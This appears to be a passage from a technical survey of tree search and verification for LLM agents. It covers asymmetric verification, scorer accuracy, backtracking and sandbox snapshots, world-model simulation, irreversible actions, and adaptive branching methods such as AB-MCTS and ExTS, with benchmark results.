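The judges in Li and colleagues' experiment worked from a record of each run. A scorer with its own tools can instead gather outside evidence to check an answer, and some answers are much easier to check than to find. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on BrowseComp in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. In one question, the agent must identify a 1992 video game from several clues about its series, such as that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent may have to read about dozens of games to find the right one, but it can check a suggested game with a few searches.

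Zeng and colleagues turned the search agent into a verifier by changing its instructions. The verifier uses the same search tool to test whether a proposed answer meets the question's conditions, then gives a confidence score. With the open model GLM-4.5, finding an answer took 75.3 tool calls on average and checking one took 18.0.

The majority vote of eight runs was right 35.7% of the time. Making 24 more runs took about 560 extra tool calls and raised its accuracy to 40.8%. Having a verifier check the eight existing answers instead took about 100 extra calls, and a vote weighted by the verifier's confidence was right 45% of the time.

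The checks reached a higher score with less than a fifth of the extra calls. Their accuracy lead over the larger vote is uncertain, because it was only about four questions out of 100 chosen at random. Each of the eight checks took about 12 or 13 calls, roughly half the 23 or so that each of the 24 extra runs took, so the saving in calls per answer was smaller than it appears from the averages. The checks were still a better use of calls because the right answer was often already in the pool. At least one of 32 runs was right on 67% of the questions, while the vote was right on 40.8%.

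Checking an answer can take almost as many tool calls as finding it. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, the model K2 needed 6.2 tool calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it. On XBench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues judged finding and checking about equally hard and didn't use a verifier. Tongyi DeepResearch is built for web research but did poorly as a verifier, so they had GLM-4.5 check its answers. With 16 runs and those checks, it reached 69% on BrowseComp, compared with 43% for a single run.

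All of these checks apply to finished answers, and most states inside a tree don't have an answer to check yet. Even if they did, checking all 112 states of the ten-step beam search at 18 calls each would take about 2,000 tool calls. Zeng and colleagues leave checking during the search to future work. For now, their results support a careful check at the end of a search more than one at every step.

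### The 90% threshold from 2024, and newer judges

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure how accurate a scorer must be before tree search is worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for maths problems, and the study compared tree search with best-of-5, repeated correction of one program, and a single program written without search. No agent acted in an environment.

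To control the scorer's accuracy, the researchers calculated each program's score from the true answer and then flipped a chosen share of the scores, so that bad programs looked good and good ones looked bad. Tree search did worse than best-of-5 when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less. At 90%, its results rose sharply and overtook the other methods, so the crossover lies somewhere between 80% and 90%. On the database tasks, an accuracy of about 80% was enough to beat a single program.

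Even a perfect scorer brought only modest gains. On Spider, a set of database questions, tree search with perfect scores solved 76.2%, compared with 71.0% for best-of-5 and 62.3% for a single program. With the best-performing realistic scorer, a CodeLlama-13B model trained to judge queries, tree search solved 67.5% and best-of-5 solved 70.3%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it wrote many complete programs to judge each partial one.

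The models of that time fell short of the threshold on database queries. GPT-4-Turbo scored the right query above the wrong one about 76% of the time, which corresponds in the earlier table to a Δ/σ of 1 and a useful pool of two or three candidates. On the maths programs, it scored the right one higher 93.8% of the time.

Running the programs helped more than changing the model. In half of CodeLlama-13B's sampled mistakes on one set of database questions, it preferred a query that wouldn't run. When Chen and colleagues gave every failing query a score of zero and showed the scorer the results of the others, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 67.0% to 90.0% on Spider.

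Since then, models have improved greatly, but judging an agent's run by reading it is still unreliable. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), Han, Zeng and colleagues asked newer models to decide whether 203 agent runs had succeeded, on tasks from fields such as finance, robotics and office work. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 47.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 43 of the 47 successful runs but also 124 of the 156 failures. Convincing failures like these can lead a wider search to pick a worse answer.

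Access to files and tools made little difference by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 56.8% balanced accuracy when it could inspect the files the agent had produced. Han and colleagues then gave it written guidance on how to plan its checks, look for evidence and record what it found, refined using its mistakes on other tasks. Balanced accuracy rose to 63.4%. When the judge used this guidance to choose among stored runs, success rose from 22.9% with one run to 45.5% with ten. A scorer far below 90% accuracy can therefore still make extra runs worthwhile, although the test covered only 14 underlying tasks.

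In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 do professional tasks, such as writing financial reports, ten times each, and compared what the versions claimed. When all ten agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time, and voting over more runs can't correct an error that every run shares. When they disagreed, at least one version had the right value in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

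The verifier uses the same model as the agent. It checks the source files to settle disagreements between runs and looks for evidence against the claims that all the runs share. On five benchmarks, choosing a run this way beat a single run by 4.4 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1 points with Claude Opus 4.8. It also beat voting and judging by reading on every benchmark. An ordinary agent with the same files and tools got only about half of this gain. When the verifier could also correct the chosen report, the gains grew to 6.2 and 6.4 points.

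Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 runs, or about $4 per run. Ten attempts at a task therefore cost about $40 before any checking, and gain four to six points over one $4 attempt.

### Searching without a scorer

Scoring accounts for half of the calls in a tree search that rates every new state, so another option is to drop the scorer. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, guide the search with the probabilities that the model computes anyway when it writes a step. They adapt Levin tree search, an algorithm from 2018 that always expands the state with the lowest value of

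cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is the number of steps taken to reach state s and π(s) is the probability that the model would take exactly those steps. For π(s), the program multiplies the probabilities of the steps along the path.

In the shopping task, suppose the model gives its three queries probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their costs are 1/0.5 = 2, 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 and 1/0.2 = 5, so the search expands the most likely query first. If each product on the resulting page has a probability of 0.4, its cost is 2/(0.5 × 0.4) = 10. A greedy search would stay with the first query, but this search tries the other two before going deeper and reaches the page with the right sizes without scoring any pages.

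The method also guarantees that the number of expansions before the search reaches a finished run is at most the lowest g/π among the finished runs in the tree. If a five-step run has a probability of 0.8 at each step, then π is 0.33 and the search needs at most 15 expansions, or 45 proposals at b = 3. If the probabilities are 0.5, the limit is 160 expansions. The search returns the first finished run it expands, but the method doesn't guarantee that this run is right.

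Pendurkar and Sharon tested the method on text puzzles: stacking blocks, logical deduction and sorting five numbers. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and b was 3. They mainly compared the method with a depth-first search, which follows the best-looking step and goes back only when it gets stuck. On the first two puzzles, the depth-first search used the same small model as its scorer, so each step counted twice towards the budget.

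The team set the budget just high enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. Levin tree search was more accurate in 21 of 28 combinations of model and task and equally accurate in the other seven. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 70.4% of the deduction problems, compared with 49.0% for depth-first search, and 28.6% of the four-step block puzzles, compared with 19.0%. In the sorting task, neither method used any of the budget for scoring, so any difference came only from search order. On that task, Levin tree search was three to five points more accurate with three of the models and equally accurate with Llama 3.1 8B.

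With a budget of 15 on the four-step block puzzles, depth-first search did slightly better because it commits early and reaches an answer sooner. Beam search with k = 3 did about as well on the easiest puzzles, but on harder ones it used up the budget continuing three runs at once.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those for perplexity, which also comes from the model's own probabilities. Dalal and colleagues used perplexity to choose which candidates to keep, while Levin tree search uses probability only to decide what to try next. Levin tree search also stops at the first finished run, so it never picks the highest score from a large pool of answers. Pendurkar and Sharon didn't compare it with a single run or with best-of-N, so their results show that a small model's probabilities guide search better than its ratings of its own steps, which require extra calls, but not that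 the search is worth the calls it uses.

An agent on a website would face two further difficulties. Its developer needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. And in a search box, the model can write the same request in many ways, each with a small share of the probability, so a good request can look unlikely. The method should work better on pages with a short list of buttons, where each action has only one wording.

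## Backtracking: the price of returning to an earlier state

Levin tree search, best-first search and MCTS all move between branches, but the call counts so far leave out the work this takes. Before the shopping agent can give up on one query and try another, the website has to be back on the search page, which a model call can't do. People use the word "backtracking" for three operations that take very different amounts of work.

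In text reasoning, it means dropping a line of thought, and the only cost is the new call.

An agent that acts in an environment has to restore that environment too. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that delete files, install packages and rewrite code. These changes stay on the disk when the program shortens the prompt. Restoring only part of the state causes new errors. For example, some coding agents use Git, a version-control program, to return files to an earlier version, but any program still running keeps the newer versions in memory and may then rely on files that no longer exist.

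To undo an action that affects the outside world, an agent must take another action there, such as cancelling an order it placed. This second action may cost money, or there may be no action that works.

### Reset and replay

Koh and colleagues return to a state by resetting the website and replaying the actions that led there. The browser's back button would be quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text typed into the page. The agent's next action might then refer to a button that is no longer on the screen.

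A jump to a state at depth j therefore takes one reset and j replayed actions. Suppose a search visits 20 states arranged as four branches, each five steps deep. If it follows each branch to the end before starting the next, it takes 20 actions and three resets. If it adds one step to each branch in turn, it takes 60 actions and 19 resets. Both orders use the same number of model calls, but at two seconds per action and ten per reset, the first spends 70 seconds on the website and the second spends 310.

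Beam search jumps between states in this way at every step. The ten-step example with b = 4 and k = 3 tries 112 actions, and on a single copy of the website it would replay another 540 to get back to the parent states. If each action were a web search that cost one cent and had to be repeated during replay, the fees would be $6.52 instead of $1.12.

Koh and colleagues' rule that a new state starts with its parent's score also reduces backtracking. Suppose the search expands a node at depth 2 with b = 5. Scoring all five children immediately would require visiting each one, which takes four resets and 13 actions. With inherited scores, the program visits a child only when the search picks it. But all five siblings start with the same score, so the scores don't help the search choose which to visit first.

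Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, timed this search on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. The search took 2.5 to 3 times as many actions as an agent without search, but 9 to 12 times as long, at 749 to 972 seconds per task depending on the site. Resets and replays account for only part of the extra time, because the search also makes many more model calls.

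### Shorter ways back on a website

Branch-and-Browse (He et al., October 2025) avoids most of the replay by loading the nearest saved web address on the path to the target state and repeating only the actions after it. For example, if a product page has its own address, returning to the state where a size is selected takes one page load and one click, instead of a reset and three actions.

The agent also saves work by recording what it has tried on each page. When another branch reaches the same page, the model reads the record and can avoid repeating a useless click. A background process uses saved copies of pages to assess branches that the search hasn't explored yet. It follows a link in advance if the page gives the link's address, but it leaves typing and menu choices until the search returns to the live page.

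On the WebArena tasks that it solved, Branch-and-Browse took 12.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.8 for Koh and colleagues' search. Faster returns to earlier states accounted for less than half of the saving. Turning off the short replay raised the average time only slightly, and by less than turning off the background process did. He and colleagues explain that model reasoning usually takes more of the running time than replay does.

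In tests of branching factor and depth by He and colleagues, going from a linear run to b = 5 and d = 2 raised success from 23.9% to 33.7% and added 3.4 minutes per task. They gave every setting the same search budget, by default 10 exploration steps per task, to equalise interactions and model queries. The deepest search still took 51% longer than the linear run. The times probably cover only solved tasks, since the 12.4 minutes for the deepest search matches the average for those.

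Replay also assumes that a website behaves the same way twice. The program by Dihan and colleagues checks this by replaying the path in a second browser tab and, before each action, comparing the part of the page around the button or field with a saved copy. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged. It also jumps directly to a saved address, but only if the page there looked the same after a refresh.

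Their agent returned to an earlier state at least once in about 40% of the WebArena tasks it solved, and five or more times in fewer than 3%. The careful replay added little. Of the 13 tasks the full system gained over plain tree search, 11 came from better rules for choosing the next action and two from the trial run in a second tab. Saved addresses and special handling of irreversible actions added none. Dihan and colleagues warn that the trial may always fail on sites whose pages change constantly, which would leave the agent with a single run.

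### Saving the whole computer

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that its developer controls, so a program can save the entire state and restore it later. Dong and colleagues measured how long this takes by replaying coding agents' tree searches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each search ran for 30 rounds of MCTS, with an average of about 26 saves and 28 returns to an earlier state.

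| Method | Time to save a state | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and replay its commands | 0.31 s (once per search) | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.0019 s |

Replay returns to an earlier state by copying the files, restarting the agent and running its earlier commands again. With this method, 28 returns take about six and a half minutes, and copying the files accounts for only 4% of that time. CubeSandbox and E2B instead save and restore a whole virtual machine, which takes each of them about 40 seconds per search.

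DeltaBox saves only what has changed. In these searches, an average step changed 12% of the agent's working memory and about 0.005% of its files. After each action, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and starts a new one on top, so returning to an earlier state means switching to an earlier set of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running process, which it can duplicate in about a millisecond. It saves while the agent waits for the model, so saving adds no delay.

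State handling took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1 to 2% with DeltaBox. The two large shares depend on a fast model, because they imply that all the model calls and commands in a 30-round search took only about a minute. If each model call took a minute, E2B's 40 seconds of state handling would be a small part of the running time.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, a simpler tool that gives each branch its own view of the files. The time to create a branch doesn't depend on the number of files, and the time to keep a branch's changes grows with the number of changes. BranchFS covers only files, so a program can still remember a different version of the files from the one in its branch.

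### An agent that chooses where to return

Fast snapshots don't settle which saved state to resume. In most of the methods so far, a fixed rule decides, usually from scores. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, leave the decision to the model that does the task. An October 2026 system from Meta, it works in rounds:

1. In a role called Reflection, the model reads the task and a short summary, or card, of every saved state. It picks one state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there.
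2. The program restores that state, including a snapshot of the code if the task is a programming one.
3. In a role called Execution, the model carries out the instruction with its usual tools. It finishes by saving a new state with a card or by proposing a final answer.
4. In the Reflection role, the model accepts the proposal or picks another state to resume.

This design also deals with context limits, the caps on how much text a model can read in one call. An ordinary agent's history fills up with failed attempts. In TreeFlex, the Reflection record grows by one card per saved state, and Execution reads only the path it is working on. For research questions, the path contains only cards, since the agent can fetch a document again. For programming, it includes the full history when that fits, because error messages are hard to summarise accurately.

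Li, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a TreeFlex agent. They tested it eight times on each of 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. They also trained a flat agent, which keeps its whole history in one context, and FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each.

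| Agent | Context limit (tokens) | Average accuracy | At least one of eight runs right | Searches and page reads per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | 32,000 | 41.5% | 56.0% | 5.4 |
| Flat agent | 254,000 | 42.7% | 54.7% | 8.0 |
| FoldAgent | 32,000 | 42.8% | 55.3% | 12.8 |
| TreeFlex | 32,000 | 48.8% | 66.0% | 30.4 |

In the fourth column, TreeFlex leads the flat agent by 10 points when a question counts as solved if any of the eight answers is right. A user would have to check the answers to know whether one was right. With a majority vote among eight runs, TreeFlex reached 53.9% and the flat agent 44.8%.

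Giving the flat agent eight times as much context barely helped, so context length wasn't its main problem. TreeFlex also made almost six times as many searches and page reads as the flat agent and generated about seven times as many tokens. A vote among five flat runs, with 27 searches and reads in total, was right 44.0% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a single TreeFlex run with about 30. The extra searching therefore explains only part of TreeFlex's lead.

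It is less clear how much the returns themselves contributed. Late in training, Reflection chose the root, where every search has to start, 23% of the time, and another earlier state on the same path only 2% of the time. A version trained with a different weighting branched in 83% of its runs instead of 59%, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. TreeFlex may help as much by giving each piece of work a short history as by letting the agent go back.

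The programming results support the same conclusion. With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, TreeFlex solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and FoldAgent solved 43.3%, but TreeFlex took 29 minutes per run and FoldAgent took six. Training raised TreeFlex's success rate from 51.1% to 54.9%, while the share of runs that returned to an earlier state fell from 43% to 12%. The comparison did not include a flat agent.

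### Predicting the result instead of acting

An agent's developer can't reset or copy someone else's website. Gu and colleagues therefore built WebDreamer, in which a model predicts how the page would change after each candidate action. A scorer rates the predicted outcomes, and the agent carries out only the best-rated action at each step.

With GPT-4o, WebDreamer solved 23.6% of the 233 VisualWebArena tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent without search and 26.2% for Koh and colleagues' real search. It took about a quarter of the time that real search did. On 100 tasks on live websites, where real search wasn't possible, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37%. The gain was much smaller when the scorer rated the actions directly, without predictions.

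WebDreamer beat the agent without search by less when it predicted two or three steps ahead than when it predicted one. With the longer predictions, the model proposed actions that the predicted page didn't offer, and every branch began to look plausible. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) also predicts only one step. When the predicted results look poor, its program shows the model why, so that the model can propose a better action.

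In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate such predictions are in text environments. They compared models given three examples with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs. They also had agents complete tasks inside the trained simulator, then repeated those actions in the real environment. The last column is the success rate of the repeated actions divided by the success rate of agents that worked only in the real environment.

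| Environment | Next state exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Next state exactly right, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Success of simulated runs relative to real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

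Differences in accuracy matter more over several steps. If errors are independent, five predictions in a row are all right 93% of the time at 98.6% accuracy, but only 31% of the time at 79.1%. The TextWorld figure is too low, because different wordings can describe the same state. Simulation was accurate enough for long runs in the environments with fixed rules, but not in WebShop, where simulating the query "66 x 66 blackout shades" requires knowing which products the shop sells. When the simulation began from real search results, the relative success of GPT-4o's runs rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

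Even good simulators become less accurate as a simulation gets longer. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that its simulator passed 96.8% of checks on the simulated state in the first five steps and 91.7% after step 25. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the simulating model relevant tutorials, which improved results over the baselines by up to 23.4% on part of OSWorld and 16.3% on part of WebArena. The tutorials helped most in longer simulations.

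Planning with a bad simulator can be worse than not planning at all. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares ways of planning in a small test environment. An agent that planned three steps ahead with a verified program as its simulator scored 7.5, the same as one that planned with the real environment's rules. A simple rule with no planning scored 5.0, while an agent that planned two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0, although some of those failures came from replies that could not be parsed.

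Agents also have to use the predictions well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted the results.

### Emails, orders and other final actions

An agent can't undo a sent email or a placed order by backtracking. If it buys the wrong shades, every branch it tries afterward starts with that purchase already made.

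Dihan and colleagues' search accounts for actions that can't be undone. Before a click, the program flags most buttons as possibly irreversible, except those with labels such as "search" or "back". After the click, it checks whether the browser sent a request that normally changes data on the server. If so, it marks every earlier state as invalid and makes the current state the new root. The search postpones flagged actions and keeps at most one of them when it shortens its list of options. Only about 37% of the flagged actions made a lasting change, so the search also delays many harmless ones.

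Restoring a sandbox snapshot doesn't undo changes on other people's computers. Dong and colleagues suggest that remote services could offer cancellable transactions, hold back outputs, or provide actions that compensate for earlier ones. Holding back output suits email well, because each branch can write a draft and the program can send only the one from the branch it keeps.

Simulation can also catch some mistakes just before a final action. Li, Wang and colleagues had WebShop agents simulate the checkout before buying and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With at most two such checks, all seven agents improved. The share of tasks solved rose from 17.7% to 33.3% for GPT-4-Turbo, from 51.0% to 53.3% for GPT-5, and from 61.0% to 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More checks didn't reliably help. GPT-4-Turbo fell back to 25.6% when it could make up to 50, and the best result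 for any agent was 65.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to four checks.

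## A new branch or a deeper one: rules that decide during the search

In most of the searches described so far, a developer chose the branching factor b in advance and the search applied it at every node. Because a language model can always write another query or another program, any fixed b is arbitrary. With b = 5, a search writes five queries even if the first one found the right shades, and it stops at five even if the sixth would have been "66 x 66 blackout shades".

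Some methods instead decide during the search whether to widen or deepen the tree. At every node, the next model call can either create a new child, which makes the tree wider, or continue from an existing child, which makes it deeper. These methods treat the new child as an option that competes with the existing ones.

### Widening on a schedule

Progressive widening, a rule from Go programs of about 2007, lets a node have more children the more often the search visits it. In the form given in *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025), the number of children is

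⌊c · N^α⌋

where N is the number of visits to the node, c and α are constants that the developer sets, and the brackets mean rounding down. With c = 1 and α = 0.5, a node has two children after 4 visits, four after 16 and ten after 100. The visits in between go to existing children. *VisInteract* applies a version of this rule to an agent's single actions, such as database queries and questions to the user, and adds a fixed maximum.

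The rule uses visit counts and doesn't directly use scores, although MCTS visits high-scoring nodes more often. *Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which searches for strategies to fine-tune a language model, sets no limit on children and always expands the highest-scoring node in the tree. Because a node can always get more children, the model that proposes strategies could keep repeating the same one, so the program logs every attempt and its outcome, and the model reads the log before each new proposal. Xu and colleagues' Width-Limited Tree Search caps the number of nodes in each layer but has no rule for when a particular node should get another child.

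### AB-MCTS: a random draw between two options

Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS) estimates how good a new child is likely to be and compares that with the estimate for continuing from an existing one. The method comes from Sakana AI, and Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Wider or Deeper?* on programming and machine-learning tasks. Each node holds a complete answer, such as a program, and a check outside the model scores it between 0 and 1. For a program, the score can be the share of public tests it passes.

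At each node, the search has two options. GEN generates a new child from that node, and CONT continues into an existing child. In the simpler version of the method, each option has a Beta distribution, which describes how likely different values between 0 and 1 are. It has two parameters, and its average is the first divided by their sum. As the sum grows, the distribution gets narrower. One round works as follows:

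1. The search starts at the root, which holds only the task.
2. The program draws one random value from GEN's distribution and one from CONT's, and takes the option with the higher value. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs.
3. If CONT wins, the search moves to one of the existing children and repeats step 2 there. If GEN wins, the model writes a new answer. At the root it works from the task alone, and lower down it improves the node's answer using feedback such as error messages.
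4. The outside check scores the new answer.
5. The program updates GEN at the node where the answer was created and CONT at the nodes above it. It adds the score to the first parameter and one minus the score to the second.

Both distributions start as Beta(0.5, 0.5), which assumes almost nothing about the scores.

Suppose a node has three children that scored 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The scores add up to 1.0 and their shortfalls from a perfect score add up to 2.0, so GEN is Beta(1.5, 2.5), with an average of 0.375. The search has also refined the existing answers twice, and the new versions scored 0.9 and 0.7, so CONT is Beta(2.1, 0.9), with an average of 0.7. The table gives each option's chance of winning the draw, and how that chance would change if the refinements had scored differently.

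| Scores of the refinements so far | CONT | Search continues | Search creates a new child |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 59% | 41% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | Beta(2.1, 0.9) | 84% | 16% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | Beta(0.9, 2.1) | 39% | 61% |

After two good refinements, the search mostly goes deeper, but it still writes a new answer about one time in six. Two bad refinements make a new answer the more likely choice, and the program never needs a value for the branching factor b.

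A second version, AB-MCTS-M, groups scores by child instead of pooling them all. It fits a statistical model in which each child has its own quality and the children vary around a common average. A new child has no scores yet, so the model estimates its quality from how much the existing children differ. If they differ a lot, a new one might be far better than any of them, so the draw for a new child is more likely to be high.

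### What AB-MCTS gained

Inoue and colleagues let every method generate 128 answers per problem. Standard MCTS added five children at each expansion. The other baselines were best-of-N and sequential refinement, in which the model keeps improving a single answer. The table shows the share of problems solved on CodeContest, a set of competition programming problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. For each ARC-AGI puzzle, the model writes a program that transforms one grid into another.

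| Method | CodeContest, GPT-4o | CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 37.9% | 43.2% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Sequential refinement | 30.1% | 41.6% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Standard MCTS | 37.5% | 43.8% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| AB-MCTS, Beta version | 40.4% | 44.8% | 14.0% | 16.6% |
| AB-MCTS-M | 40.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% | 16.0% |

With GPT-4o, AB-MCTS led on CodeContest from about 32 generated answers onwards and finished almost three points ahead of best-of-N. With DeepSeek-V3, its lead over standard MCTS was only about one point. On ARC-AGI, it beat standard MCTS by two to five points but still scored below best-of-N at this budget. When Inoue and colleagues raised the budget to 512 answers with DeepSeek-V3, best-of-N began to level off and AB-MCTS passed it.

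AB-MCTS-M was also run on three competitions from MLE-Bench, in which the model writes programs that train machine-learning systems on real data. Each candidate could run for up to an hour on a powerful GPU. The table shows error for the first two tasks, so lower is better, while higher is better for the third.

| Method | Predicting properties of materials | Identifying a text's author | Predicting which pizza requests succeed |
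|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.065 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Sequential refinement | 0.059 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Standard MCTS | 0.076 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| AB-MCTS-M | 0.060 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Each task had a different winner among the three baselines, while AB-MCTS-M was the best method or very close to it on all three tasks. That is a good argument for a rule that adapts, since nobody knows in advance whether fresh starts or careful revision will work better on a new task. However, Inoue and colleagues ran each competition once with one model, so any single result could be luck.

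In a later experiment on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the methods could make 250 calls on each of 120 tasks. According to Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, best-of-N with OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the tasks and AB-MCTS for 27.5%, a difference of about five tasks. The gap became clear only after about 50 calls. A version of AB-MCTS that also chose among three models at each step solved more than 30%.

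These figures count a task as solved if any of the 250 programs was right. When a simple rule had to pick two answers to submit, the three-model version's score fell from over 30% to 19.2%. The puzzle's example grids guided the search, and a program can reproduce those and still fail on the test grid.

### Why small budgets grow wide, shallow trees

In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) of Amazon studied searches limited to tens or hundreds of evaluations, each of which generates and checks one candidate. They argue that standard MCTS uses such a budget poorly, for three reasons.

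First, it generates all of a node's children before it expands any of them. With five children per node, 20 evaluations reach at most four levels, even if all of them follow the most promising path.

Second, the bonus for rarely visited branches outweighs the scores. The usual weight for that bonus is √2, and candidates in these tasks often have similar scores. Suppose five children have each had one visit and score between 0.5 and 0.65. After a second visit to the best one, its bonus is about 1.34, while the other four have bonuses of about 1.89. This gap of 0.55 is larger than any difference in score, so the search visits all four again before it returns to the best child.

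Third, a poor node gets as many children as a good one.

Tuning the weight did not solve this. Fang and Wang tried weights from 1.0 to 2.0 on programming problems, and standard MCTS solved between 44.3% and 45.6% of them. They didn't report results for a weight below 1.0, and since the scores were so close together, a much smaller weight is the obvious one to try.

### The virtual child

The ExTS method rescales the scores so that the worst candidate so far counts as 0 and the best as 1, then adjusts the scale nonlinearly so that only the top candidates stand out. With the default settings, a rescaled score of 0.9 becomes 0.71, and 0.5 becomes 0.16. ExTS also discounts any branch whose attempts often fail, and its exploration bonus shrinks faster with each visit than the one in standard MCTS.

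At each node, the program then estimates a score for a virtual child, one that doesn't exist yet. It draws a few scores at random from the node's record, which holds the node's own score and those of the valid candidates beneath it. The average of these scores, after the same rescaling and discounting, is the estimate. The program adds the bonus that the virtual child would have if the search had visited it as often as the average existing child. If the total is higher than that of the best existing child, the search creates a new child. Otherwise, it moves down into the best existing one.

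Fang and Wang traced one of these choices in a run that was improving the instructions for a question-answering program. The node had one child. The search had made 28 attempts below the node, including the one that created the child, and 4 had succeeded. Of the 24 attempts counted for the child, 3 had succeeded.

| | Success rate | Weight after discounting | Average rescaled score | Bonus | Total |
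|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing child | 3 of 24 | 0.053 | 0.626 | 0.212 | 0.245 |
| Virtual child | 4 of 28 | 0.064 | 0.396 | 0.212 | 0.237 |

The two bonuses are equal, so the choice depends on the scores. The virtual child's score varies with the random draw, and the table gives its average total. Its score is higher than the existing child's about a quarter of the time. In this run it was lower, so the search went deeper and, two levels further down, produced the best candidate of the run.

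The virtual child and AB-MCTS's GEN option both estimate the value of adding a new branch to a node. GEN uses a Beta distribution that starts from an assumed prior and is updated only with scores from the node's direct children, while the virtual child reuses every score found below the node and needs no prior. Neither accounts for the number of calls remaining. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) chooses nodes more greedily as the budget runs out, and *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* compares another budget-guided search with AB-MCTS-M on maths text.

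### Only good nodes may branch

ExTS also allows a node below the root to have a second child only if that node's score is above the bottom quarter of all candidates so far. Every node can have one child whatever its score, so a weak first draft can still be improved.

The second gate is a version of progressive widening. Any node that passes the first gate can have up to three children. The root, or a node in the top quarter, can have a fourth once it has 64 visits and a fifth at 128. In a search with 128 evaluations, the root can add its fourth child about halfway through and its fifth only at the end, and few other nodes reach 64 visits. For most of the tree, ExTS therefore has a fixed maximum of b = 3 and decides whether to add the second and third children.

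On programming problems, removing the quality condition on widening reduced the share solved from 46.2% to 44.9%, below the 45.6% of standard MCTS. Applying the first gate to the root as well lowered the share by a percentage point, because a search whose first candidates are poor then has few ways to start over.

### Results of ExTS

Fang and Wang tested ExTS on five tasks with the same default settings, comparing it on each task with the search method that specialists use. The last column shows results after they changed one or two settings per task. The DROP figures measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and the other figures are percentages correct.

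| Task | What a node holds | Strongest competing method | ExTS, default settings | ExTS, adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | Instructions for Qwen3-8B | 58.6 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| HoVeR (checking claims) | Instructions for Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 51.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | A program | 45.6 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| K-MSE (identifying molecules from spectra) | A molecule | 89.8 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
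| DROP (reading comprehension) | A workflow of model calls | 89.3 | 91.0 | 91.5 |

The only large gain is on HotpotQA, where the competing method's results varied by about five points across its three runs. Fang and Wang report an average relative gain of 5.5%, but that figure uses the weaker of two competitors on LiveCodeBench and DROP, and only the hard problems on LiveCodeBench. Against the strongest competitor on each full task, the average is about 3%, and more than two thirds of it comes from HotpotQA.

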